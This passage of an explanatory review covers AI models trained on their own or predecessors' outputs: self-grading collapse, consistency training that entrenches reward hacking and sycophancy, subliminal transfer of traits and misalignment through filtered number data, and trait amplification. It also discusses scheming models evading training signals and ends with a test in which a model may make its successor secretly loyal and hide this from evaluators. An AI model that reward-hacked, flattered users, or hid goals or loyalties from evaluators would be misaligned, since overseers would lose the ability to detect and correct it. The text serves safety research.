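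Mixing in original data limits the effect. Under the same formula, the preferred style in the example settles at about 52.5% if half of each generation's data come from the first model, and at about 69% if a tenth do. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed share of reference data keeps the lineage within a bounded distance of that data. Selection can't produce anything that the first model never would, because it only changes how often existing outputs appear.

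More than one group may do the selecting. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) model a system in which the model's owner chooses what the next model learns and the public choose what to share. If the two groups' favourite outputs partly overlap, only the outputs that both favour survive. For example, if the owner likes short answers and the public like funny ones, the surviving answers are both short and funny. If the groups share no favourites, only the owner's survive, and the public's preferences affect only the selection among those. Falahati and colleagues also prove that whenever the favourites differ, no process of this kind can at once keep both sides' distinctive favourites, give both sides equal influence, and make the result independent of the first model.

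The owner's advantage depends on how the problem is set up. The owner's selection trains the next model directly, while the public's reaches it only through the pool of shared data. If both selections fed into each model equally, and from very large pools, their effects would multiply, their order would not matter, and the outputs with the highest combined reward would survive. This setup also assumes that tastes never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change and finds that people's preferences and the model's outputs can then drift together. This formalises the worry that people may correct an AI using opinions the AI helped to form. Mixing original data into the training stabilises this loop too.

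### Where a chain of learners ends up

Long before language models, researchers studied how languages change as each generation of children learns from the last, a process called iterated learning. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior, whatever data the first learner saw. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) explains how the result applies to AI.

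In such a chain, each learner sees data d and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each hypothesis h, p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h)·p(h), where p(h) is the prior. The learner then samples one hypothesis from these probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. If one learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, so is the next learner's, because generating data from a hypothesis and then sampling a new one by Bayes' rule leaves that distribution unchanged. From any other starting distribution, the chain moves towards the prior.

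Suppose a language can have rule A or rule B, and every learner starts out 80% confident in A. Each speaker gives the next learner one example, which fits the speaker's rule 90% of the time. If the first speaker uses B, the next learner adopts A with probability 37%, the one after that with probability 57%, and the tenth with probability 79.9%. The first speaker's influence, measured as the gap from 80%, shrinks to about 53% of its previous size with each learner. With more examples per learner, this influence would fade more slowly, but the probability of adopting A would still approach 80%.

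When each learner learns from the previous one's output, the first speaker's errors fade, but so does anything true that the speaker knew and the learners' shared bias doesn't favour. Only that bias remains, because every generation applies it again, while the original evidence enters only once. For the same reason, filters and human choices that are repeated in each generation have a more lasting influence than the first dataset.

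The forgetting can be quick. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a result that, with n possible hypotheses and a fixed amount of teaching per generation, a chain stops learning anything new after about log n × log log n rounds, or roughly a few dozen for a million hypotheses. The paper presents teaching schedules that keep the prior from dominating but cannot preserve the exact balance of the original beliefs.

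The theorem needs strong assumptions. All the learners must share one prior and reason by Bayes' rule, each must learn only from the one before, and it must be possible to get from any hypothesis to any other. They must also choose hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability. If the learners in the example always adopted the likelier rule, each would follow the one example it heard, and the chain would settle at 50% instead of 80%. A lineage that keeps its original data also breaks the assumptions, because later generations then learn from more than the generation before.

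Researchers have run such chains on language models to measure their assumptions about proportions, causes and everyday quantities. The model makes an estimate, the experimenters generate new data from it, and the model makes another estimate from those data. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) questions whether the final estimates reveal a prior, because a model may produce estimates almost deterministically instead of sampling them, and it proposes a way to distinguish the two patterns. These experiments pass information through prompts without changing the model's weights. If each successor starts from its predecessor's weights, training can change the prior, and the theorem no longer determines where the lineage will end up.

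## Models that grade their own training

A good verifier keeps errors out of synthetic data, but it is often expensive, and for many tasks none exists. Developers therefore often let a model grade its own answers, then train it on the ones it rates highest. This can help even though the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it.

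### The gap between checking and producing

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sharpening" for training a model on those of its own answers that it rates highest. A language model can easily compute the probability it gives to a particular answer, but finding the most probable answer is much harder because there are too many possible answers to check. The model can instead sample 50 answers, keep the one it considers most probable, and train on that. After training on enough questions this way, it directly produces the kind of answer it previously rated highly but seldom found. No information enters from outside, so the model only gets better at using what it already has.

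Sharpening therefore mainly corrects optimisation errors. If a model assigns high probability to a falsehood, sharpening makes it repeat the falsehood more often. Sharpening also requires the model to produce good answers at least occasionally. If it produces the right proof once in 1,000 attempts, 50 samples have only about a 5% chance of including it. Huang, Block and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement if it is designed to explore unusual answers.

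Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model can gain this way. Their generation-verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right, 30 contain errors it can detect, and 30 contain errors it can't. Discarding the detectable errors leaves 70 answers, of which 40, or 57%, are right, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy is 17 points. A successor that learns to answer in the same proportions as the filtered set is also right 57% of the time, but all its errors are of the kind the first model couldn't detect. Unless the successor is better at checking, its gap is zero and the gains stop. The undetected errors have grown from 30% of the answers to 43%.

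In experiments on school maths problems, Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It closed about as fast for a model with 72 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion. The answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at a problem, later models were less likely than the original to solve it at least once, perhaps because grading errors had removed rare correct answers from the training data.

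The gap depends on the kind of task. On trivia questions, a 72-billion-parameter model was right 41% of the time, but its gap was below one point. A model that can't produce the date of a king's death is no better at checking one, so self-grading doesn't correct this kind of world-model error. The same model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles, but checking its own solutions added 17 points. Smaller models gained almost nothing, because checking a sudoku also takes reasoning they lacked.

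Song and colleagues also had models check one another. The gap was larger when the checker was more capable, and smaller when the answers came from a more capable model, whose mistakes were harder to detect. An older model's grades may therefore become less and less useful for training its successors.

Later systems have sometimes kept improving for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about images, trained without external data, was still improving after five iterations. But a rising score doesn't show that the gap remains, because scores can rise for other reasons. In Song and colleagues' experiments, part of the first round's gain came from models learning to put their answers in the required format.

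### Training on the majority's answer

A model can also grade itself by voting. It answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. At each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the majority answer and 0 if it didn't.

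At first, training on the agreement reward worked about as well as training on the true answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the agreement reward jumped, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving. After 1,200 steps, the model trained on the agreement reward answered every problem with some incoherent text and the number 1.

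A model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers can earn the highest possible reward by always giving the same answer, without doing any maths. Even before that point, voting entrenches errors on individual questions. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer wins an outright majority of 32 votes more than 80% of the time. Training then makes that answer more common, which makes the next vote more one-sided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that optimising this kind of reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

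Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. Developers can stop training in time if they have the true answers to a small set of test problems, and 1% of the training set was enough. They can take the votes from the original model instead of the latest one, so that the answer key doesn't change along with the model. Or they can train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they can find without the true answers by choosing those where the votes agree most.

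Such collapses are common. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards for agreement and for confidence, and all but one of its models ran into trouble in long training runs. The exception, a model specialised in maths, still collapsed when the reward was confidence. But the damage may be narrow. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after a majority-vote collapse in maths, models performed about as well as before on coding and general knowledge. Their reasoning remained mostly orderly, but they had learned to end it with the same wrong answer, whereas the model that answered 1 to everything wrote gibberish.

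### A vote or a program as the answer key

In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues had a model write the questions as well. They trained two copies of the model in turn, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger earned rewards for writing questions to which the Solver gave conflicting answers. The Solver then trained on a selection of these questions, treating its own most common answer to each as correct. After three iterations, a 4-billion-parameter model had gained 6.49 points on maths benchmarks.

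Meanwhile, the accuracy of the answer key fell from 79% to 63%, according to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026). In VisPlay, a similar system for images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

The questions became harder, so these figures don't show that the Solver got worse at any particular question. The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions that the Solver answers least consistently, and this steers training towards the questions on which a majority vote is least reliable. More rounds would probably make the answer key even less accurate, and the harm from its wrong answers could eventually outweigh the benefit of practice.

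A little outside information may be enough to prevent this. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which uses some questions with known answers, the accuracy of the model's own labels rose over three iterations even though the questions became harder. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the Challenger a few human-written examples.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a Python interpreter. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to find the true output. The model must then work out the program, input or output from the other two, and it earns a reward only if Python confirms its solution. For each task it proposes, the model also earns 1 minus the share of its attempts that succeed, or nothing if they all succeed or all fail. A task that it solves a quarter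 of the time therefore earns 0.75.

Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points in this way. Two 7-billion-parameter models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in maths, although all their training tasks were about code. Unlike R-Zero's votes, the answer key stays accurate as the tasks get harder, because Python runs a difficult program as reliably as an easy one.

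The Python interpreter removes false labels from the lineage, but it checks only the answer, not the model's values. One version of the model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues called the "uh-oh moment". A solution's reward depends only on the answer and its format, so this training would not discourage such reasoning if the answer was right.

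A program can also calculate correctly from a false premise. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* describes a system in which a model turns a picture into a list of claims, such as that a mug is red and stands to the left of a book. A program then writes questions and calculates the answers from that list. If the list has the wrong colour, the program will reliably produce a wrong answer. The system therefore uses a visual checker to test each claim, and the reliability of the answers depends on the checker's accuracy.

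The difference between checkable and uncheckable tasks also appears when a model repeatedly revises its work without any training. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) let a model revise its answers for up to 20 cycles. They found no rule violations in code or maths, where the rules were easy to test, but 170 violations on 63 questions about factual truth. More than half of those violations were fabrications.

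### Self-training on models with known flaws

Most of these experiments measure whether answers are correct. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute measured how consistency training affects behavioural flaws. Consistency training is any method that teaches a model to give similar outputs across different samples, wordings or formats, usually without human labels. Majority-vote training is one example.

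Africa and Mani created 108 models with deliberate flaws. They gave each of five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters one of four flaws and repeated this with five random seeds, then added one version of each flaw in two models with 70 billion parameters. The flaws were

- reward hacking, which they taught with examples of cheating on tests and graders;
- emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour after narrow training, here on risky financial advice;
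- a spurious correlation, in which the model treats any restaurant review that mentions ambiance as positive;
- sycophancy, which they taught with about 20 maths examples in which the user is right and the model agrees, so that it also agrees with users who are wrong.

They then applied seven methods. In the first five, the flawed model writes its own training answers.

| Method | What the model learns from |
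|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three answers |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers generated in different ways, chosen by a separate ranking model |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that stay the same in at least one other format |
| Self-refinement | Its own revision of a draft |
| Self-rewarding | Answers labelled with its own score |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | Giving the same answer with and without a misleading cue |
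| Activation consistency training | Having the same internal activity with and without the cue |

Across 602 runs, the effect depended on the flaw. The next table gives the average changes in percentage points. The "no selection" column shows a control in which the model trained on a single answer to each question, with no scoring or choosing.

| Flaw | Runs that reduced it | Change, first five methods, 7–20 billion parameters | Change with no selection | Change at 70 billion parameters |
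|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −7.1 | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −0.8 | −22.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +1.2 | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | −0.7 | +8.2 |

The other 75% of sycophancy runs include any that left the flaw unchanged. Individual results varied so widely that the standard deviation was often larger than the average change. Before this training, the models showed sycophancy in 78% of tests, reward hacking in 76% and emergent misalignment in 18%. The average changes for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters therefore correspond to pass-on factors of about 1.05, 0.88 and 0.90. But Africa and Mani ran only one round of training, so nobody knows whether a second round would have the same effect.

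The last two methods had much larger effects, reducing reward hacking by 55 and 49 points and increasing sycophancy by 19 and 10. However, the models they produced scored only 28% and 26% on a four-option general knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. Reward hacking may therefore have fallen partly because the models lost the ability to cheat, which takes much more ability than agreeing with the user.

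Earlier work had found that these two methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. The earlier models normally answered honestly when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so copying those answers spread honesty. Here the models' answers often contained the flaw even without such a cue.

### Selection or a shift in the training text?

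Many of these methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that the effect on flaws depends on η(s), the probability that an answer with score s is flawed. If η never falls as s rises, the top-scored answer is at least as likely to be flawed as a randomly chosen one, and adding candidates never makes it less likely to be flawed. If η never rises as s rises, both results reverse.

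Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and 30% of the high-scoring answers and 10% of the low-scoring ones flatter the user. A random answer has a 20% chance of flattering the user. The highest-scoring of three random answers has a 27.5% chance, because it comes from the high-scoring half unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight. With more candidates, the chance approaches 30%.

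Africa and Mani found that η was mostly flat, typically varying by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. Selection should then make little difference, yet the flaws changed considerably. In one test on reward hacking, the self-rewarding method worked best with a single candidate, which leaves nothing to select, and had no effect with eight. They conclude that the flaws changed mainly because the answers a model writes for training differ as a whole from its usual output, whichever candidate it keeps.

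The control without selection supports this for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, which fell in 70% and 80% of its runs, respectively. The evidence for sycophancy is less clear. Without selection, sycophancy barely changed on average, which suggests that selection contributes to its growth, but it fell in only 30% of these runs. In direct comparisons, only one of the selection methods increased sycophancy significantly more than the control did. Selection was also not the only difference, because the control always chose the most likely next token, while most of the other methods sampled at random.

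Better labels did not necessarily help. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the self-written answers with answers from an unmodified model of the same size, reward hacking fell further. Replacing half with answers from a much larger model almost eliminated the improvement. Using an outside reward model to choose the answers didn't stop sycophancy from growing either, and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs.

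Earlier training on human feedback seemed to protect against sycophancy. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained, but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned version, which had also learned from human feedback. Consistency training had nearly the same effect on reward hacking in both versions. This suggests that developers can limit sycophancy by using human feedback before a model starts to train on its own outputs, though the evidence comes from one model.

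### Brittle and coherent flaws

Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency tends to remove brittle flaws but reinforces coherent ones. A brittle flaw appears in only some samples or wordings, or takes a different form each time, while a coherent flaw appears in much the same form every time. Cheating is more brittle than flattery, because a model that cheats has to find a different trick for each task, whereas one that flatters can always say that the user is right.

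The evidence is a comparison of the training answers that a small and a large model wrote to the same prompts. The two models differed about ten times as much in reward hacking as in sycophancy. This fits the explanation, but the comparison doesn't measure how stable a flaw is within one model. Frequency alone can't explain the results, since both flaws started out in about three-quarters of tests.

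The distinction is harder to apply to the 70-billion-parameter models, where reward hacking rose in all ten runs. Africa and Mani hypothesize that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make these results consistent with the distinction. The distinction is a plausible explanation, but it has little predictive record so far. Unless researchers measure coherence before training and use it to predict the result, they can label any flaw that grows as coherent.

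The best evidence from outside the study concerns wrong answers in maths. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) asked why training on majority votes works when many of the votes are wrong. Each training step uses a whole batch of questions to make one change to the model's weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own answers caused less than 1% of the change in how the model responded to it. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update moved the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

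Within a batch, as across generations, errors mostly cancel unless they share a direction. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels, chosen either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table shows how closely the direction of the resulting update matches that of an update from correct labels. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means that training pushes the model the wrong way.

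| Share of labels corrupted | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random labelling errors left the direction intact, while the same number of systematic errors reversed it. Errors in real majority votes behaved like the random ones. Rewards that favour one kind of answer on every question, such as those from a learned reward model, gave values slightly but measurably below 1. Values slightly above 1 are measurement error.

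Wilson and colleagues judge coherence by comparing errors across questions, while Africa and Mani look at whether a flaw survives a change of sample or wording. A habit such as flattery is coherent in both senses. Together, the two studies support the claim that self-training tolerates scattered mistakes but is vulnerable to habits, which is narrower than the original hypothesis. A model's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk, because a rare habit can harm the model's successor more than frequent random mistakes can.

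But self-training can turn scattered errors into a coherent flaw. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from majority votes accumulated slightly faster over nine training steps than independent errors would. After 20 steps, the majority answer of the model trained on true answers was right on 84.5% of test problems, compared with 77.2% for the model trained on votes and 74.7% for the original. In Shafayat and colleagues' much longer runs, a model ended up giving every problem the same answer, though its mistakes had presumably begun as different wrong answers to different problems.

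Africa and Mani did not test scheming, but they expect it to be coherent and goal-directed. If they are right, consistency training could entrench it. A scheming model might also answer every training question well because doing so serves its plan. Its samples would then agree with one another and with any answer key, so neither voting on answers nor checking them with a Python interpreter would produce a training signal to change the model's aims.

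## Traits passed on through training data

Developers can check answers and remove objectionable text before a successor trains on the data, but some traits get through even a strict filter. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026) and called the effect subliminal learning.

### An owl preference hidden in numbers

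In a well-known experiment, researchers used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to tell a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed every reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the owl instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more often than it had before training. Control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction, did not show this change. Students trained on the output of misaligned teachers also became misaligned.

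In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment and confirmed the effect, but found that its size varied greatly. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher instructed to favour Donald Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite, as happened with elephants, dogs and tigers. A Gemma model showed smaller effects than Qwen, and a Ministral model showed almost none.

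A simple classifier trained to distinguish the teachers' lists from the control lists did only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.53 when chance is 0.5.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how numbers can carry a preference. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. This makes the teacher more likely to answer "owl" and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers acquires a similar shift, which then affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but left the instruction in place, the student no longer learned the preference. The account also predicts which preferences will not pass on. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's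 vector to an untrained model did not make it favour the animal, and students did not learn those preferences either.

### What a shared starting point guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that a small enough training step in which the student imitates the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss the teacher was trained on.

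The reasoning is short if we measure the mismatch between their outputs by squared error. Suppose one small training step on the trait changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Its outputs on the number prompts then change by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. A small step of gradient descent towards those outputs changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

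Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The teacher's change reduced its loss on the trait, so a student whose change overlaps with the teacher's also reduces that loss, or at worst leaves it the same.

In a simple network with two weights, the tendency to say "owl" might equal the first weight, and the output on number prompts might equal the sum of both. Training on owls would raise the teacher's first weight by 1, which would also raise its number output by 1. Gradient descent would match that output by raising both of the student's weights by 0.5, so the student would pick up half of the teacher's owl tendency. In a network with a different starting point, the tendency to say "owl" might depend on a third weight that has no effect on numbers, and the student would then not pick it up.

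The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, and it covers only small steps. It also shows that a shared start is sufficient for this kind of influence, but not whether it is necessary.

### Does it depend on the training method or the model family?

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is weak at very low and very high ranks. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, but neither passed on when all the weights were trained.

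The effect also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student, trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for behaviour to spread. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank training, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that it does not require low-rank training. Nor do the teacher and student need to share starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture, according to that paper.

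Traits usually transfer much more weakly between model families than within one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words, then had it answer unrelated requests. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters by training on those answers, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

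Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers, and they can also pass through a selection of existing text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that starts with pairs of answers already ranked by people or models. It keeps the pairs for which a biasing instruction most increases a teacher model's preference for the higher-ranked answer. Training on these pairs passes the bias to students from other families, although the biased teacher writes none of the text.

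Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also tested a misaligned teacher that writes no text. The student answered harmless prompts itself, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than when it imitated the teacher's answers. The prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher determined the kinds of task in which it appeared most strongly. A content filter offers little protection here, because the student's own text may be harmless. Using the same method with an aligned teacher could also reverse the misalignment.

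Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tried to block the effect during training. They penalised the student for moving too far in the direction associated with the trait, which reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. Developers can apply this penalty only if they already know which trait to guard against.

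### Ten generations of owls

These experiments cover one step from teacher to student. Vo and colleagues ran ten such steps in a row. They fine-tuned the first teacher, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, on 90 exchanges in which it chose the owl, and used no text about owls to train the later models. They then had the teacher continue 30,000 number lists and kept only the replies made of digits, spaces and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these replies, had it write numbers to train the next copy, and so on.

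In three such lineages, every generation answered 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. The pass-on factor was therefore about 0.56 at the first step, the only one where the training data changed from owl text to numbers. It averaged 0.90 over the next nine steps, rising from 0.86 in the earlier ones to 0.93 in the later ones. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually disappear or level off.

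Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted from the original model's, along the direction in which the owl teachers' activity had shifted. They took this direction from the teachers of the other two lineages to keep the test independent. By generation ten, students retained about 57.5% of the teacher's shift at the layer the researchers mainly used, but only 21.1% of the behaviour.

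Removing Qwen's default system prompt widened the gap. None of the tenth-generation students' 180 answers then mentioned an owl, but the internal shift was still present on every question. The researchers measured how each of these students differed internally from the original model and added that difference to the original model's activity. The original model then named owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt. The same procedure had no effect with students from two control lineages, one without a teacher that preferred owls and one in which the preference had failed to pass on. A developer who tested only the students' answers without the default prompt would have wrongly concluded that the preference was gone.

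The internal measurement alone does not identify the trait, because a direction built from two sets of prompts about dolphins also gave positive readings in the owl students. The main probe also requires the original teachers, which a developer looking for an unknown trait would not have.

The decay rates may not be typical either. The share of output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers with equally strong preferences for owls. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three main teachers because most of those teachers' output passed. All three lineages used one small model, low-rank training and a harmless trait, and every generation restarted from the same base model.

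### Copying a trait and selecting for it

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) left the trait visible in the training text. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave each model one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misalignment, misanthropy or pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model with the trait then answered questions about personal dilemmas, and the researchers trained the original model on these answers and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait. A trait counted as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than the first trained model's.

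In most of these runs, the trait held steady or faded. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40, but when the first model trained on 26, the trait fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The researchers repeated the run that had shown growth ten times with the same first model and new random seeds, and the growth never recurred. Sycophancy grew again in five of its ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model. With more data, traits lasted for up to 20 cycles without growing. In a version that tested three of the traits using free-form documents instead of answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

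Growth usually damaged the writing. The superstitious model ended up producing little but lucky emojis, which a developer would notice at once.

Preference training, by contrast, reliably amplified traits over a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the latest model's weights. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They always took the preferred answer from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. The growth was sometimes extreme, and sentences became shorter, but the judge usually still rated the text as coherent. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. It remained only with large datasets and a constant learning rate, and even then it stopped after the second cycle.

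If a model mentions luck in 30% of its answers, a successor that imitates it perfectly will also do so in 30%, and an imperfect copy will often do so less. Preference training that favors the latest model's answers over the original model's instead rewards whatever distinguishes the two, so it can push the rate above 30%. If each round of training continues from the latest weights, its effect adds to those of earlier rounds.

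This deliberately simple version of DPO simulates users who always prefer the newest model, but real users might stop preferring a trait once it becomes exaggerated. Roe and colleagues also used small datasets, two model families and only 12 test questions per trait, so the results may not hold for a large company's training process.

### How the goblins multiplied

OpenAI's models provide a natural example of a trait that grew, the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly noticed it in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in its metaphors asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin"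 by 52%, but neither rise seemed alarming at the time.

A bigger increase in mentions of goblins followed with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that most of them came from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose prompt called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

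The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures also increased without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion.

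OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and because some playful answers mentioned goblins, the model began to mention them more often. Its outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a surplus of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

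In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to curb these mentions.

The case combines the two processes that Roe and colleagues studied separately. The reward repeatedly selected answers that mentioned creatures, and fine-tuning copied them. OpenAI doesn't report how much each process contributed to the rise in GPT-5.5, and it ran no comparison with either one removed. Roe and colleagues' experiments suggest that copying alone would more likely have diluted the habit.

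In this made-up example, a habit starts in 1% of outputs. Copying keeps 90% of it in each generation, roughly the average that Vo and colleagues found after the first step. Where selection occurs, it comes before copying and doubles the odds that a training example shows the habit.

| What happens in each generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0.6% | 0.3% |
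| Selection and copying | 15% | 66% |
| Selection and copying for five generations, then copying only | 15% | 9% |

While the habit is rare, even weaker selection will outweigh the loss from copying, as long as it raises the habit's share by more than about 11% per generation. The last row shows why removing a bad reward may not be enough. Unless developers also clean the data, the habit is still nine times as common five generations later as it was at the start.

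In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found a similar contrast in tiny models that write the code and training data for their own offspring. The parts of this inherited text under selection adapted, while the rest drifted. In one lineage, a copying error changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment that never ran as code, so there was no selection for or against it. All 20 of that model's offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

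### What models read about AI

A model's behaviour can also influence its successors through what people write about it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI affects how a model behaves. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 500 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. For two of the models, synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly made up about 1% of the training text. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in high-stakes scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

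| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations like those in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the current model's values and hide that loyalty from evaluators.

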